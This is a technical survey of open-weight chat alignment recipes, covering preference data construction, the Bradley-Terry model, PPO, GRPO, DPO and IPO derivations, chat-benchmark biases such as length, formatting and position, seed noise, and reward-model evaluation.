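# Open-weight chat alignment recipes since 2023: the effects of base model, preference data and training objective

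## The parts of a chat alignment recipe and how its result is scored

A chat alignment recipe is the sequence of training steps that turns a language model into a chat assistant. It starts from a base model, a network trained only to predict the next piece of text in web pages, books and code. The developer then trains this model on example conversations and on comparisons between better and worse answers, and chooses a training objective that determines how the model learns from the comparisons. Published recipes differ in the base model, the source of the prompts and preferences, and the objective. Most of what people believe about these choices rests on benchmark scores, which are also flawed.

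Open recipes of this kind effectively began in 2023. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without reinforcement learning, appeared that May. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of his post-training course that many groups were then struggling to reproduce the older reinforcement learning pipeline in the open, and that most models described as aligned had only been trained to imitate example answers. Open teams took until about autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work. Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 came out that season, and many variants of DPO followed.

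### One prompt from base model to assistant

A base model may answer the prompt "Why does bread dough rise? Answer in under 80 words." But it may equally continue with another quiz question or a recipe, since both kinds of continuation appear in text on the web.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer gathers prompts with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers. The loss usually covers only the assistant's words, so the model sees the prompt but isn't trained to predict it. After SFT, the model mostly replies in the right format and stops when it has finished. But imitating good answers doesn't teach the model which of two plausible replies is worse.

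A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one that a judge has marked as better (the chosen response) and one marked as worse (the rejected response). *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a typical way to build one. Four models from a larger pool answer the prompt, and GPT-4o grades each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average becomes the chosen response, and the pipeline draws the rejected one at random from the lower-scoring answers. If the prompt sets a length limit, a correct 95-word explanation of yeast and carbon dioxide could lose to a correct 60-word one on instruction following alone. Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 271,409 preference pairs.

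The quality gap in a preference pair and the source of its responses both matter in later experiments. The quality gap is how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one. An on-policy response comes from the model being trained or a very recent version of it. Tülu 3 mixes some on-policy responses with responses from other models.

Preference training then changes the model, now called the policy, which is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, is used to measure how far the policy has moved. In training based on proximal policy optimization (PPO), the developer first trains a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. The policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A KL penalty grows as the policy's output distribution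 moves away from the reference model's, and a coefficient called beta controls the penalty's strength. This is the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A direct loss such as DPO trains the policy on the preference data without a separate reward model. DPO is a pairwise loss, which means it depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores, while a pointwise loss pushes each response's score separately.

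The policy produced by the last stage is the assistant. Recent recipes put more stages between SFT and preference training. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents an eight-stage Amazon recipe in which SFT is followed by six rounds of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use, and then by a final preference stage.

### The Bradley-Terry model

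Reward models and DPO both need a rule that turns scores into preferences. The standard one goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Let $r(x,y)$ be the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. If two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

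Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. To fit a reward model, the developer adjusts its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response to prompt $x$ and $y_r$ is the rejected one. A pair in the wrong order adds much more to this loss than one the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, which adds almost nothing.

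The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Chang and colleagues ran one reward model over several preference datasets. In a dataset drawn from votes on a public chat site, chosen responses averaged 17.06 and rejected ones 12.08. In the older HH-RLHF dataset, the averages were −4.23 and −8.41. The gaps are similar, and the datasets can't be ranked by their average scores.

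The model also assumes that one score per response can explain every comparison, so it cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When users disagree, the fitted scores are a compromise between their preferences.

### What an open-weight release discloses

"Open-weight" means that anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and train them further. An open-weight release need not include the SFT examples, the preference pairs, the reward model or the training settings, and many releases omit some or all of these. Chang and colleagues describe post-training recipes as "still reported thinly", with Tülu 3 among the few exceptions.

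Their own comparison shows how much the missing part can matter. Three teams trained assistants from the same base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base. On Multi-challenge, a test of instruction following over several turns, the vendor's assistant scored 36.0, INTELLECT-3 scored 36.5 and Rufus-Air scored 65.8. An outsider could not tell from the weights alone which data or rewards produced the difference.

Even full documentation does not let outsiders trace the origins of everything an assistant learns to imitate. Rufus-Air's SFT mixture comes entirely from 17 public datasets, but several of them contain answers written by DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and other models whose training data are not public.

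### The chat benchmarks

Many papers on preference objectives report results on AlpacaEval 2. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each of its 805 instructions, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Verbosity alone can change it substantially. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised the baseline model's own win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% by asking it for detailed answers instead of concise ones.

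Their remedy is a regression on the judge's verdicts. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, with answers $z_m$ and $z_b$, it predicts a win with probability

$$\sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m) - \mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{std}(\mathrm{len}(z_m) - \mathrm{len}(z_b))}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\Big).$$

The first difference represents general quality, the middle term length, and the last term how hard the instruction is. The tanh function limits the effect of very large differences in length. Setting the middle term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the judge would have preferred the model's answer if both answers had been equally long. With this correction, the range for the same model shrank to 41.9–51.6%.

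Dubois and colleagues also compared the corrected ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between answers from two anonymous models. The length correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models the evidence of improvement was only suggestive (p = 0.07). Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places under the correction, which fits the suspicion that their developers had been gaining wins through longer answers.

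Arena-Hard also uses a judge model, with 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced it, reports 90.8% agreement with the Arena's own ranking. An outside comparison, *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024), found 75.5% agreement for Arena-Hard and 64.4% for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 on a ranking of ten models. Both papers were promoting their own benchmarks, and the difference between their Arena-Hard figures suggests that such figures depend heavily on which models are ranked.

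MT-Bench, the oldest of the three, has 80 two-turn questions, and GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. Its rank correlation with the Arena is 89.9%, but its agreement falls to 22.6% on a measure that accounts for uncertainty in the rankings. It can separate strong models from weak ones but does badly with models of similar quality, which are the ones most recipe comparisons involve. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) notes that the same model often receives different grades on the same question, and includes MT-Bench mainly because earlier papers did.

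IFEval scores replies with code instead of a judge. Its roughly 500 prompts contain 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as length limits, formats and required keywords. The "under 80 words" limit in the dough prompt is an example. A reply can pass the check and still be useless, and a model can learn the familiar types without learning to follow instructions in general. IFBench tests for this second problem with 58 new constraints. In tests by Chang and colleagues, the vendor's GLM-4.5-Air assistant scored 83.0 on IFEval and 33.6 on IFBench.

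Recipes seem to be moving towards checkable tests. Rufus-Air, from September 2026, reports IFEval, IFBench, Multi-challenge and Arena-Hard v2, but not AlpacaEval 2 or MT-Bench. It also lists published scores for six other open models, of which five have an IFEval score and two have an Arena-Hard v2 score. Papers that propose new losses, such as *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), still use AlpacaEval 2. So does *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later model family from the Allen Institute, but it uses GPT-4.1 as the judge, so its scores are not directly comparable with older ones. The Olmo developers say they dislike the style of answers that score well but, as a smaller laboratory, need the attention that a high score brings.

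### Length, formatting and the judge's other habits

Length bias is hard to define because people also tend to prefer longer answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of twelve judge models, found that the judges picked the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and humans picked it in 60.2% of the same comparisons. An evaluation that removed every advantage of length would therefore depart from human preferences.

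*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) gives an example of this, comparing the verdicts of humans and an LLM judge on three sets of GPT-4 answers to the AlpacaEval questions.

| GPT-4 answers | Human win rate | Judge, uncorrected | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Prompted for quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

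The uncorrected win rate is closer to the human one in every row, so the length-controlled rate is a poor estimate of how often people would prefer the answers as written. This is consistent with the length-controlled rate's better correlation with Chatbot Arena, which concerns the order of many different models. If a recipe makes answers both longer and more informative, the length correction may discount both changes.

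Formatting has a similar effect, and the length correction does not directly adjust for it. For *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built 200 pairs of answers for each formatting feature, with the two answers identical except for that feature. An unbiased judge would choose the version with the feature half the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 86.75% and the one with lists 75.75%.

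The same bias also affects training. Zhang and colleagues took a preference dataset without bold text and added 0.7% more pairs, in which the bold version won. This raised the reward model's preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Models trained with DPO on labels from their reward models produced more bold text and lists than the starting model, even when the reward model had been trained without the added pairs.

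Human voters also reward formatting, but apparently less. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 votes in a French chat arena. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, or about a 54% chance in an otherwise even contest. This effect is not exactly comparable with the one in the paired test, which used a different measure. Adjusting for formatting moved some models but barely changed the overall ranking, and the ratings with and without the adjustment correlated at 0.985.

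The order of the two answers also affects the verdict. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges gave the same verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons after the answers were swapped. They chose whichever answer came first in both orders 15.0% of the time, and whichever came second 4.2% of the time. The direction of the bias varies by judge. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) found that, on the same inputs, DeepSeek and Qwen judges favoured the second answer while a Nemotron judge strongly favoured the first. AlpacaEval randomises the order so that neither model benefits from always being in the same position, but this doesn't remove the noise.

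Judge models also tend to favour answers from related models. In *PRIMEAPE*, nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related generator showed an advantage of 5 to 11 percentage points. *Olmo 3* uses GPT-4.1 both to label preference pairs and to judge AlpacaEval 2, so some of the gain from preference training could come from the model learning GPT-4.1's preferences. The benchmark cannot separate this effect from better answers.

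### Hyperparameter search and random seeds

If one objective scores two points higher than another on the same training data, the developer may have tuned it more. *Pre-DPO* (2025), which calls tuning crucial, first tried seven values of beta for DPO and twelve combinations of two settings for SimPO, a direct loss without a reference model. It then ran the same search over learning rates for both. This protocol is careful by the field's standards, but SimPO still got more trials because it has one more setting to tune. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) argues that SimPO's outcome is highly sensitive to its beta, so a small search can easily miss its best result.

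However, a wide search does not always close a gap. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tried up to 32 SimPO configurations, but SimPO still averaged one point below DPO across the paper's benchmarks (62.4 against 63.4) and scored almost eight points lower on AlpacaEval 2. Good settings can also take a long time to find. According to *Tulu 3*, the original DPO paper of 2023 already proposed dividing log-probabilities by response length, but nobody found good settings for that version until 2024. Tülu 3 then chose it over the alternatives.

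Scores vary with the random seed, which sets the order of training examples among other things, and tuning can make this noise look like progress. Five seeds of Tülu 3's 8B SFT model averaged between 59.8 and 60.1 across the evaluation suite, while three seeds of the 70B model averaged 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. The developers kept the best run at each size, which is sensible for a release. But the best 70B run is 1.1 points above the mean of the three, so a comparison with a rival recipe that was run only once would put the rival at that much of a disadvantage.

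Chat benchmarks are noisier. In *Learning Where It Matters*, three seeds of SimPO on a 7B Mistral model had a mean AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 33.8% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If the noise is roughly normal, the best of three equally good runs will exceed their true average by about 1.2 points on average, and the best of twelve by about 2.3. Trying twelve settings instead of seven therefore adds only about 0.4 points by chance. But comparing the best of twelve runs of a method with a single run of a baseline gives the method an advantage of about 2.3 points, so gains of two points or less deserve suspicion unless a paper reports several seeds. The method proposed in *Learning Where It Matters* beat SimPO by 4.4 points over the same three seeds, which is harder to attribute to chance.

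An average score can hide how much results vary between training runs. *CaveBench* (2026), which tests physical reasoning rather than chat, trained a model twice with KTO, a pointwise loss, changing only the seed. The two runs scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, but 35.0% and 41.5% on one group of 200 questions.

### Whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts the trained assistant

Reward models have their own benchmarks, which measure how often the model scores the better response higher. RewardBench was the first in wide use. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts. In most categories, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Developers use these scores to choose a reward model, assuming that a more accurate one will train a better assistant.

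Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the true human preference and the others as imperfect stand-ins. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome under best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model only picks the best of several finished answers. With PPO the correlation fell to 0.61, and reward models of similar accuracy led to policies of quite different quality. The experiment set the KL penalty to zero, so it probably overstates how far a policy in normal use would exploit a flawed reward model.

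Studies with real reward models also find that benchmark scores predict best-of-n results better than PPO results, and the difference is larger. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between scores on their benchmark and best-of-n results. *RM-Bench* (2024) also reports that higher scores on its benchmark go with larger best-of-n gains in code and mathematics. When Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for PPO, their benchmark identified the poor ones but did little to distinguish the rest. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality.

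*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models most directly, by measuring how people rated chat models trained with them. The study used each of nine highly rated reward models to label responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained that model with DPO on each set of labels, and entered the nine resulting models in Chatbot Arena. After 12,190 human votes, their ratings ran from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model. Four of the nine reward models produced no visible improvement. The 7B version of one reward model did clearly better than the 20B version. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the human ratings.

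That negative correlation should be read with caution, because all nine models came from the top of the RewardBench list, and a test that separates good models from bad can easily fail to rank the best ones. The most useful predictor was plain accuracy on individual human votes, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 77% for their best measures. They had many measures to choose from and only nine outcomes to fit, so that figure may be too high.

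Later papers found the same pattern with other benchmarks. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Scores on an existing multilingual benchmark explained under 10% of the variation in results, while scores on the paper's own cultural benchmark explained over 60%. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out a rationale before they decide. The accuracy of their verdicts predicted the trained policy's performance poorly, but a score that also required a sound rationale reached a correlation of 0.947 on one dataset. In each of these studies, the successful predictor was the one the paper introduced, and none of these predictors has been independently tested on new reward models.

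In PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy had different origins, for instance a reward model built on Llama's own chat version and a policy built on Tülu's SFT model. In such cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models on the benchmark failed to improve the policy at all, and changing the KL penalty did not help. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own model line instead of downloading the finished reward model.

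## How PPO, DPO and IPO turn preferences into training

PPO-style training and DPO start from the same goal, a policy that earns high scores without moving far from the reference model. For a reward function $r$, the aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises, on average over prompts,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

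*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the KL penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, and a policy trained only to maximize reward tends to collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

PPO-style training optimizes this goal by trial and error. DPO solves for the optimum analytically and fits the policy directly to the preference data. IPO (identity preference optimization) keeps the penalty but replaces the reward with the probability of winning a comparison.

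### PPO-style training step by step

The developer first fits a reward model to the preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. This model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model, with a new final layer that outputs one number. After the reward model is trained, its parameters stay fixed.

Next, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores each finished response. Text consists of discrete tokens, so the developer cannot simply differentiate the score with respect to the policy's parameters, and this is why the method needs reinforcement learning. The training signal is the score minus the KL penalty for that response:

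$$r(x,y)-\beta\big(\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Suppose a response has log-probability −60 under the reference model and −56 under the policy. With beta at 0.1, the penalty is 0.4, so a reward model score of 2.0 becomes 1.6. Implementations usually subtract the penalty token by token and add the score at the last token.

Whether 1.6 is good depends on what the policy normally earns on that prompt. A value network, trained alongside the policy, predicts the reward still to come from the prompt and the tokens so far. The advantage of a token measures how much better things turned out than this prediction. If $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$ and $V_t$ the prediction just before it, the common estimate is

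$$A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots,\qquad \delta_t=r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t.$$

With $\lambda=1$, the sum reduces to the reward received from that token on, minus the value network's prediction. Smaller values of $\lambda$ make the estimate less noisy but more dependent on the value network. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that errors in the reward model reach the policy by two routes, because the same scores train both the policy and the value network.

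The last step is the clipped update that John Schulman and colleagues introduced with PPO in 2017. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the current parameters divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. The update maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. A token with a positive advantage becomes more probable, but once its probability is 20% above the old value the expression stops rising and the push ends. A token with a negative advantage gets the mirror-image treatment. This allows several gradient steps on one batch before the policy writes a new one. The clip limits how far the policy moves from the version that wrote the batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the reference model over the whole run.

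PPO takes a lot of memory and computation. A typical setup holds four models in memory (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network) and generates text throughout training. PPO also depends on a good value network. Rafailov and colleagues show that subtracting any quantity that depends only on the prompt from the reward doesn't change the best policy, but that without a suitable one the gradient can be very noisy. The value network provides this baseline, and they think PPO is unstable partly because the baseline is hard to learn.

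Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, computes its baseline without a value network. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3, the standard deviation is about 1.87, and the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage, and the clipped update is much the same as in PPO. In the original version, the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss instead of a deduction from the reward.

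GRPO needs several responses per prompt and doesn't identify which part of a response led to its score. When all responses in a group score the same, the model learns nothing from that prompt. When the scores are nearly the same, dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies differences that may be noise in the reward model.

### Deriving DPO

DPO rests on the fact that the shared goal has an exact solution when the policy may be any probability distribution at all. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a short proof. For a single prompt, rearranging the terms of $J$ yields

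$$\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta}=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\log Z(x),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The partition function $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so $J$ is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$.

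The best policy is thus the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. If one response scores a point higher than another, the policy's odds of producing it rather than the other are $e^{1/\beta}$ times the reference model's. This factor is about 2.7 when beta is 1 and about 22,000 when beta is 0.1.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving the formula for the reward instead:

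$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Since the Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences in reward, the $\beta\log Z(x)$ that both responses share cancels. What remains is the log-ratio gap,

$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)},$$

and a judge prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$ with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. DPO puts the policy in training in place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible:

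$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta).$$

This is the reward model's loss with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the score, so papers call that quantity DPO's implicit reward. Training needs only the log-probabilities of the two recorded responses under the policy and the reference model, so the policy doesn't have to generate new responses during training.

The gradient is

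$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_r\mid x)\big].$$

The bracketed term pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor in front is near beta when the policy ranks the pair badly wrong, half of beta at the start of training, and close to zero when the pair has a large positive gap. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model could degenerate into broken text.

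*Direct Preference Optimization* recommends drawing both responses in each preference pair from the reference model. When the pairs come from elsewhere, its method is to first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses, which brings the model closer to the data. Open recipes such as Tülu 3 often use pairs that include responses from other models.

### IPO and the problem of certain preferences

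Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that the KL penalty has no effect on this closed-form solution when every judge prefers one response to another. The Bradley-Terry model can match a preference probability of 1 only with an infinite difference in reward, which gives the losing response a probability of zero whatever the value of beta.

Preferences often look certain in datasets even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer the first response and three people chosen at random label the pair, all three will agree 52% of the time. A pair with only one label, like those in Tülu 3, always looks certain.

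In PPO-style training, the reward model never outputs an infinite score, and developers often regularise it further, so it understates the preference when one response always wins. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider this underfitting crucial to keeping the final policy near the reference policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection, although stopping training early can partly replace it.

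IPO starts from a more general goal, which is to maximise the average of $\Psi(p)$ minus the KL penalty. Here $p$ is the chance that the policy's response beats one from the distribution that generated the data, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, this goal has the same optimal policy as PPO-style training and DPO. On that basis, the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats these methods as different implementations of one kind of learning from comparisons.

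The log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to them, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4. IPO replaces them with the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. The resulting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 .$$

The gap now has a finite target, and a larger beta ($\tau$ in the original paper) lowers it. If two responses are equally probable under the reference model and everyone prefers the first, IPO's best policy gives the first a probability of 62% when beta is 1 and 99.3% when beta is 0.1. DPO's best policy gives it 100% at any beta.

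The experiments in the IPO paper are very small. In one, a policy that chooses among three responses was trained for 18,000 steps on three consistent comparisons. DPO put all its probability on the overall winner at every beta, while IPO stayed near the reference when beta was high. This confirms where the two losses lead if training continues long enough. The paper has no experiments on language models, so it doesn't show how close DPO gets to that result in the few passes a chat model makes over its data.

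### One pair through both losses

A single pair makes the difference concrete. The log-probabilities below are totals over all tokens of a response.

| | Tokens | Reference model | Policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 40 | −60 | −56 | +4 |
| Rejected response | 20 | −32 | −34 | −2 |

The log-ratio gap is 4 − (−2) = 6, so training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by $e^6$, or about 400. With beta at 0.1, DPO's implied probability that a judge prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(0.6)$, or 65%, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 at the start of training to about 0.44. The gradient factor has fallen from 0.05 to 0.035 but is still positive, so the next step widens the gap. Even at a gap of 60, the gradient would still widen it, but much more weakly.

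IPO's target at the same beta is 5. The loss is $(6-5)^2=1$, and the next step narrows the gap.

DPO widens the gap without limit here because the pair has only one label. If many judges had labelled the pair and 80% had preferred the chosen response, the average DPO loss would be lowest at a gap of 13.9. The average IPO loss would be lowest at a gap of 3, because the minority votes pull the gap towards a target of −5. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states the underlying rule that a DPO step raises a response's probability when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance that the current policy implies.

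Training with either loss can leave the rejected response more probable than the chosen one. The policy's total log-probabilities are −56 for the chosen response and −34 for the rejected one, so the rejected response is still over three billion times as probable. The difference, chosen minus rejected, was −28 under the reference model, and IPO would stop at −23. DPO would reverse the order only after raising the difference by more than 28 from the reference model's value, and by then its loss is already down to 0.06. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy with zero IPO loss still has the pair in the wrong order if the reference model's log-ratio of chosen to rejected is below $-1/(2\beta)$.

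Much of this is an effect of length. The chosen response has twice as many tokens, and every token lowers the total log-probability. The policy's average log-probability per token is −1.4 for the chosen response and −1.7 for the rejected one, so the chosen response already ranks higher by that measure. SimPO builds its loss on these per-token averages.

Both losses also move the policy on any pair where it still matches the reference model. At a gap of zero, DPO's loss is 0.69 and IPO's is 25, and each can still fall. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) build on this in *Explicit Preference Optimization* to prove that, under mild assumptions, a loss of this family that improves the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor must also worsen it on prompts where the reference model is already ideal. However, their ideal policy reproduces the proportions of human preferences. PPO-style training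 and DPO share a goal with a different optimum, which moves away from the reference model wherever two responses differ in reward. The theorem is therefore partly an objection to that goal, and using reinforcement learning instead of DPO would not avoid that objection.

### Why both responses can become less probable

The gap can also be 6 when the model becomes less likely to write the response that the judge preferred. If the log-probability of the chosen response fell from −60 to −64 and that of the rejected one from −32 to −42, the changes would be −4 and −10, so the gap would still be 6 and both losses would be the same as before. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's finite target therefore doesn't guarantee that the model stays close to the reference model. The target limits the ratio between the two responses,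 but not how far each one moves from the reference model.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a small example of the missing constraint. A reference model assigns equal probability to three responses, and the data include comparisons of only the first two. The loss therefore fixes only the ratio between those two probabilities. If the optimal ratio is 2 to 1, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% minimize the loss just as well as 2%, 1% and 97%. The full objective $J$ would rule out the second solution because its KL penalty covers every response the policy might generate.

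The DPO loss allows the likelihood of the chosen response to fall, and in practice it often does. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared models before and after DPO on test data and found that the average log-likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses had fallen. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the chosen response's likelihood "likelihood displacement" and ask where the lost probability goes.

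In one experiment, models were trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. Each prompt was a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. When the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". The preferred answer also lost probability with IPO and in models that had skipped SFT.

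Shared parameters explain the effect. A model represents each word as a vector, and a DPO step moves its output in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" are similar, so the subtraction removes most of what they share. The remainder may point towards an unrelated word, or even one with the opposite meaning. The rule about true and implied chances of winning does not account for this, because in that analysis the probability of a response missing from the data does not change.

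For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal representations of the two texts. Pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement. When they used preference training to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the most similar pairs prevented this drop, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. Training on pairs of near-identical refusals can therefore make a model refuse less often, even when the pairs are labelled correctly.

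Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, blame a different feature of the loss. Its derivative with respect to a response's probability is larger for the less probable response. They assume this is the rejected response, which would mean that DPO mainly pushes bad answers down. The argument has two weaknesses. In the worked pair, the rejected response is far more probable than the chosen one because it is shorter, so the derivative is larger for the chosen response. Also, the parameter gradient uses log-probabilities, and the loss's derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal in size.

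PPO-style training has a check on displacement. If probability moves to a bad response, the policy will eventually generate it, and the reward model can give it a low score. Training on fixed preference pairs doesn't provide this correction.

### When reinforcement learning and DPO reach the same policy

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO's change of variables loses no generality in principle, because any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent form as a log-ratio between some policy and the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that DPO and RLHF share an optimum even when real preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. The result assumes that the reward model's loss has a finite minimum, which is not true for some preferences.

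Both results allow the policy to be any distribution. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove a version for restricted models. The two methods return the same policy if

- the reward model can represent exactly the same set of reward functions as the policy's log-ratios,
- the ideal solution lies within the set of policies the network can represent, and
- training finds the exact optimum at every stage.

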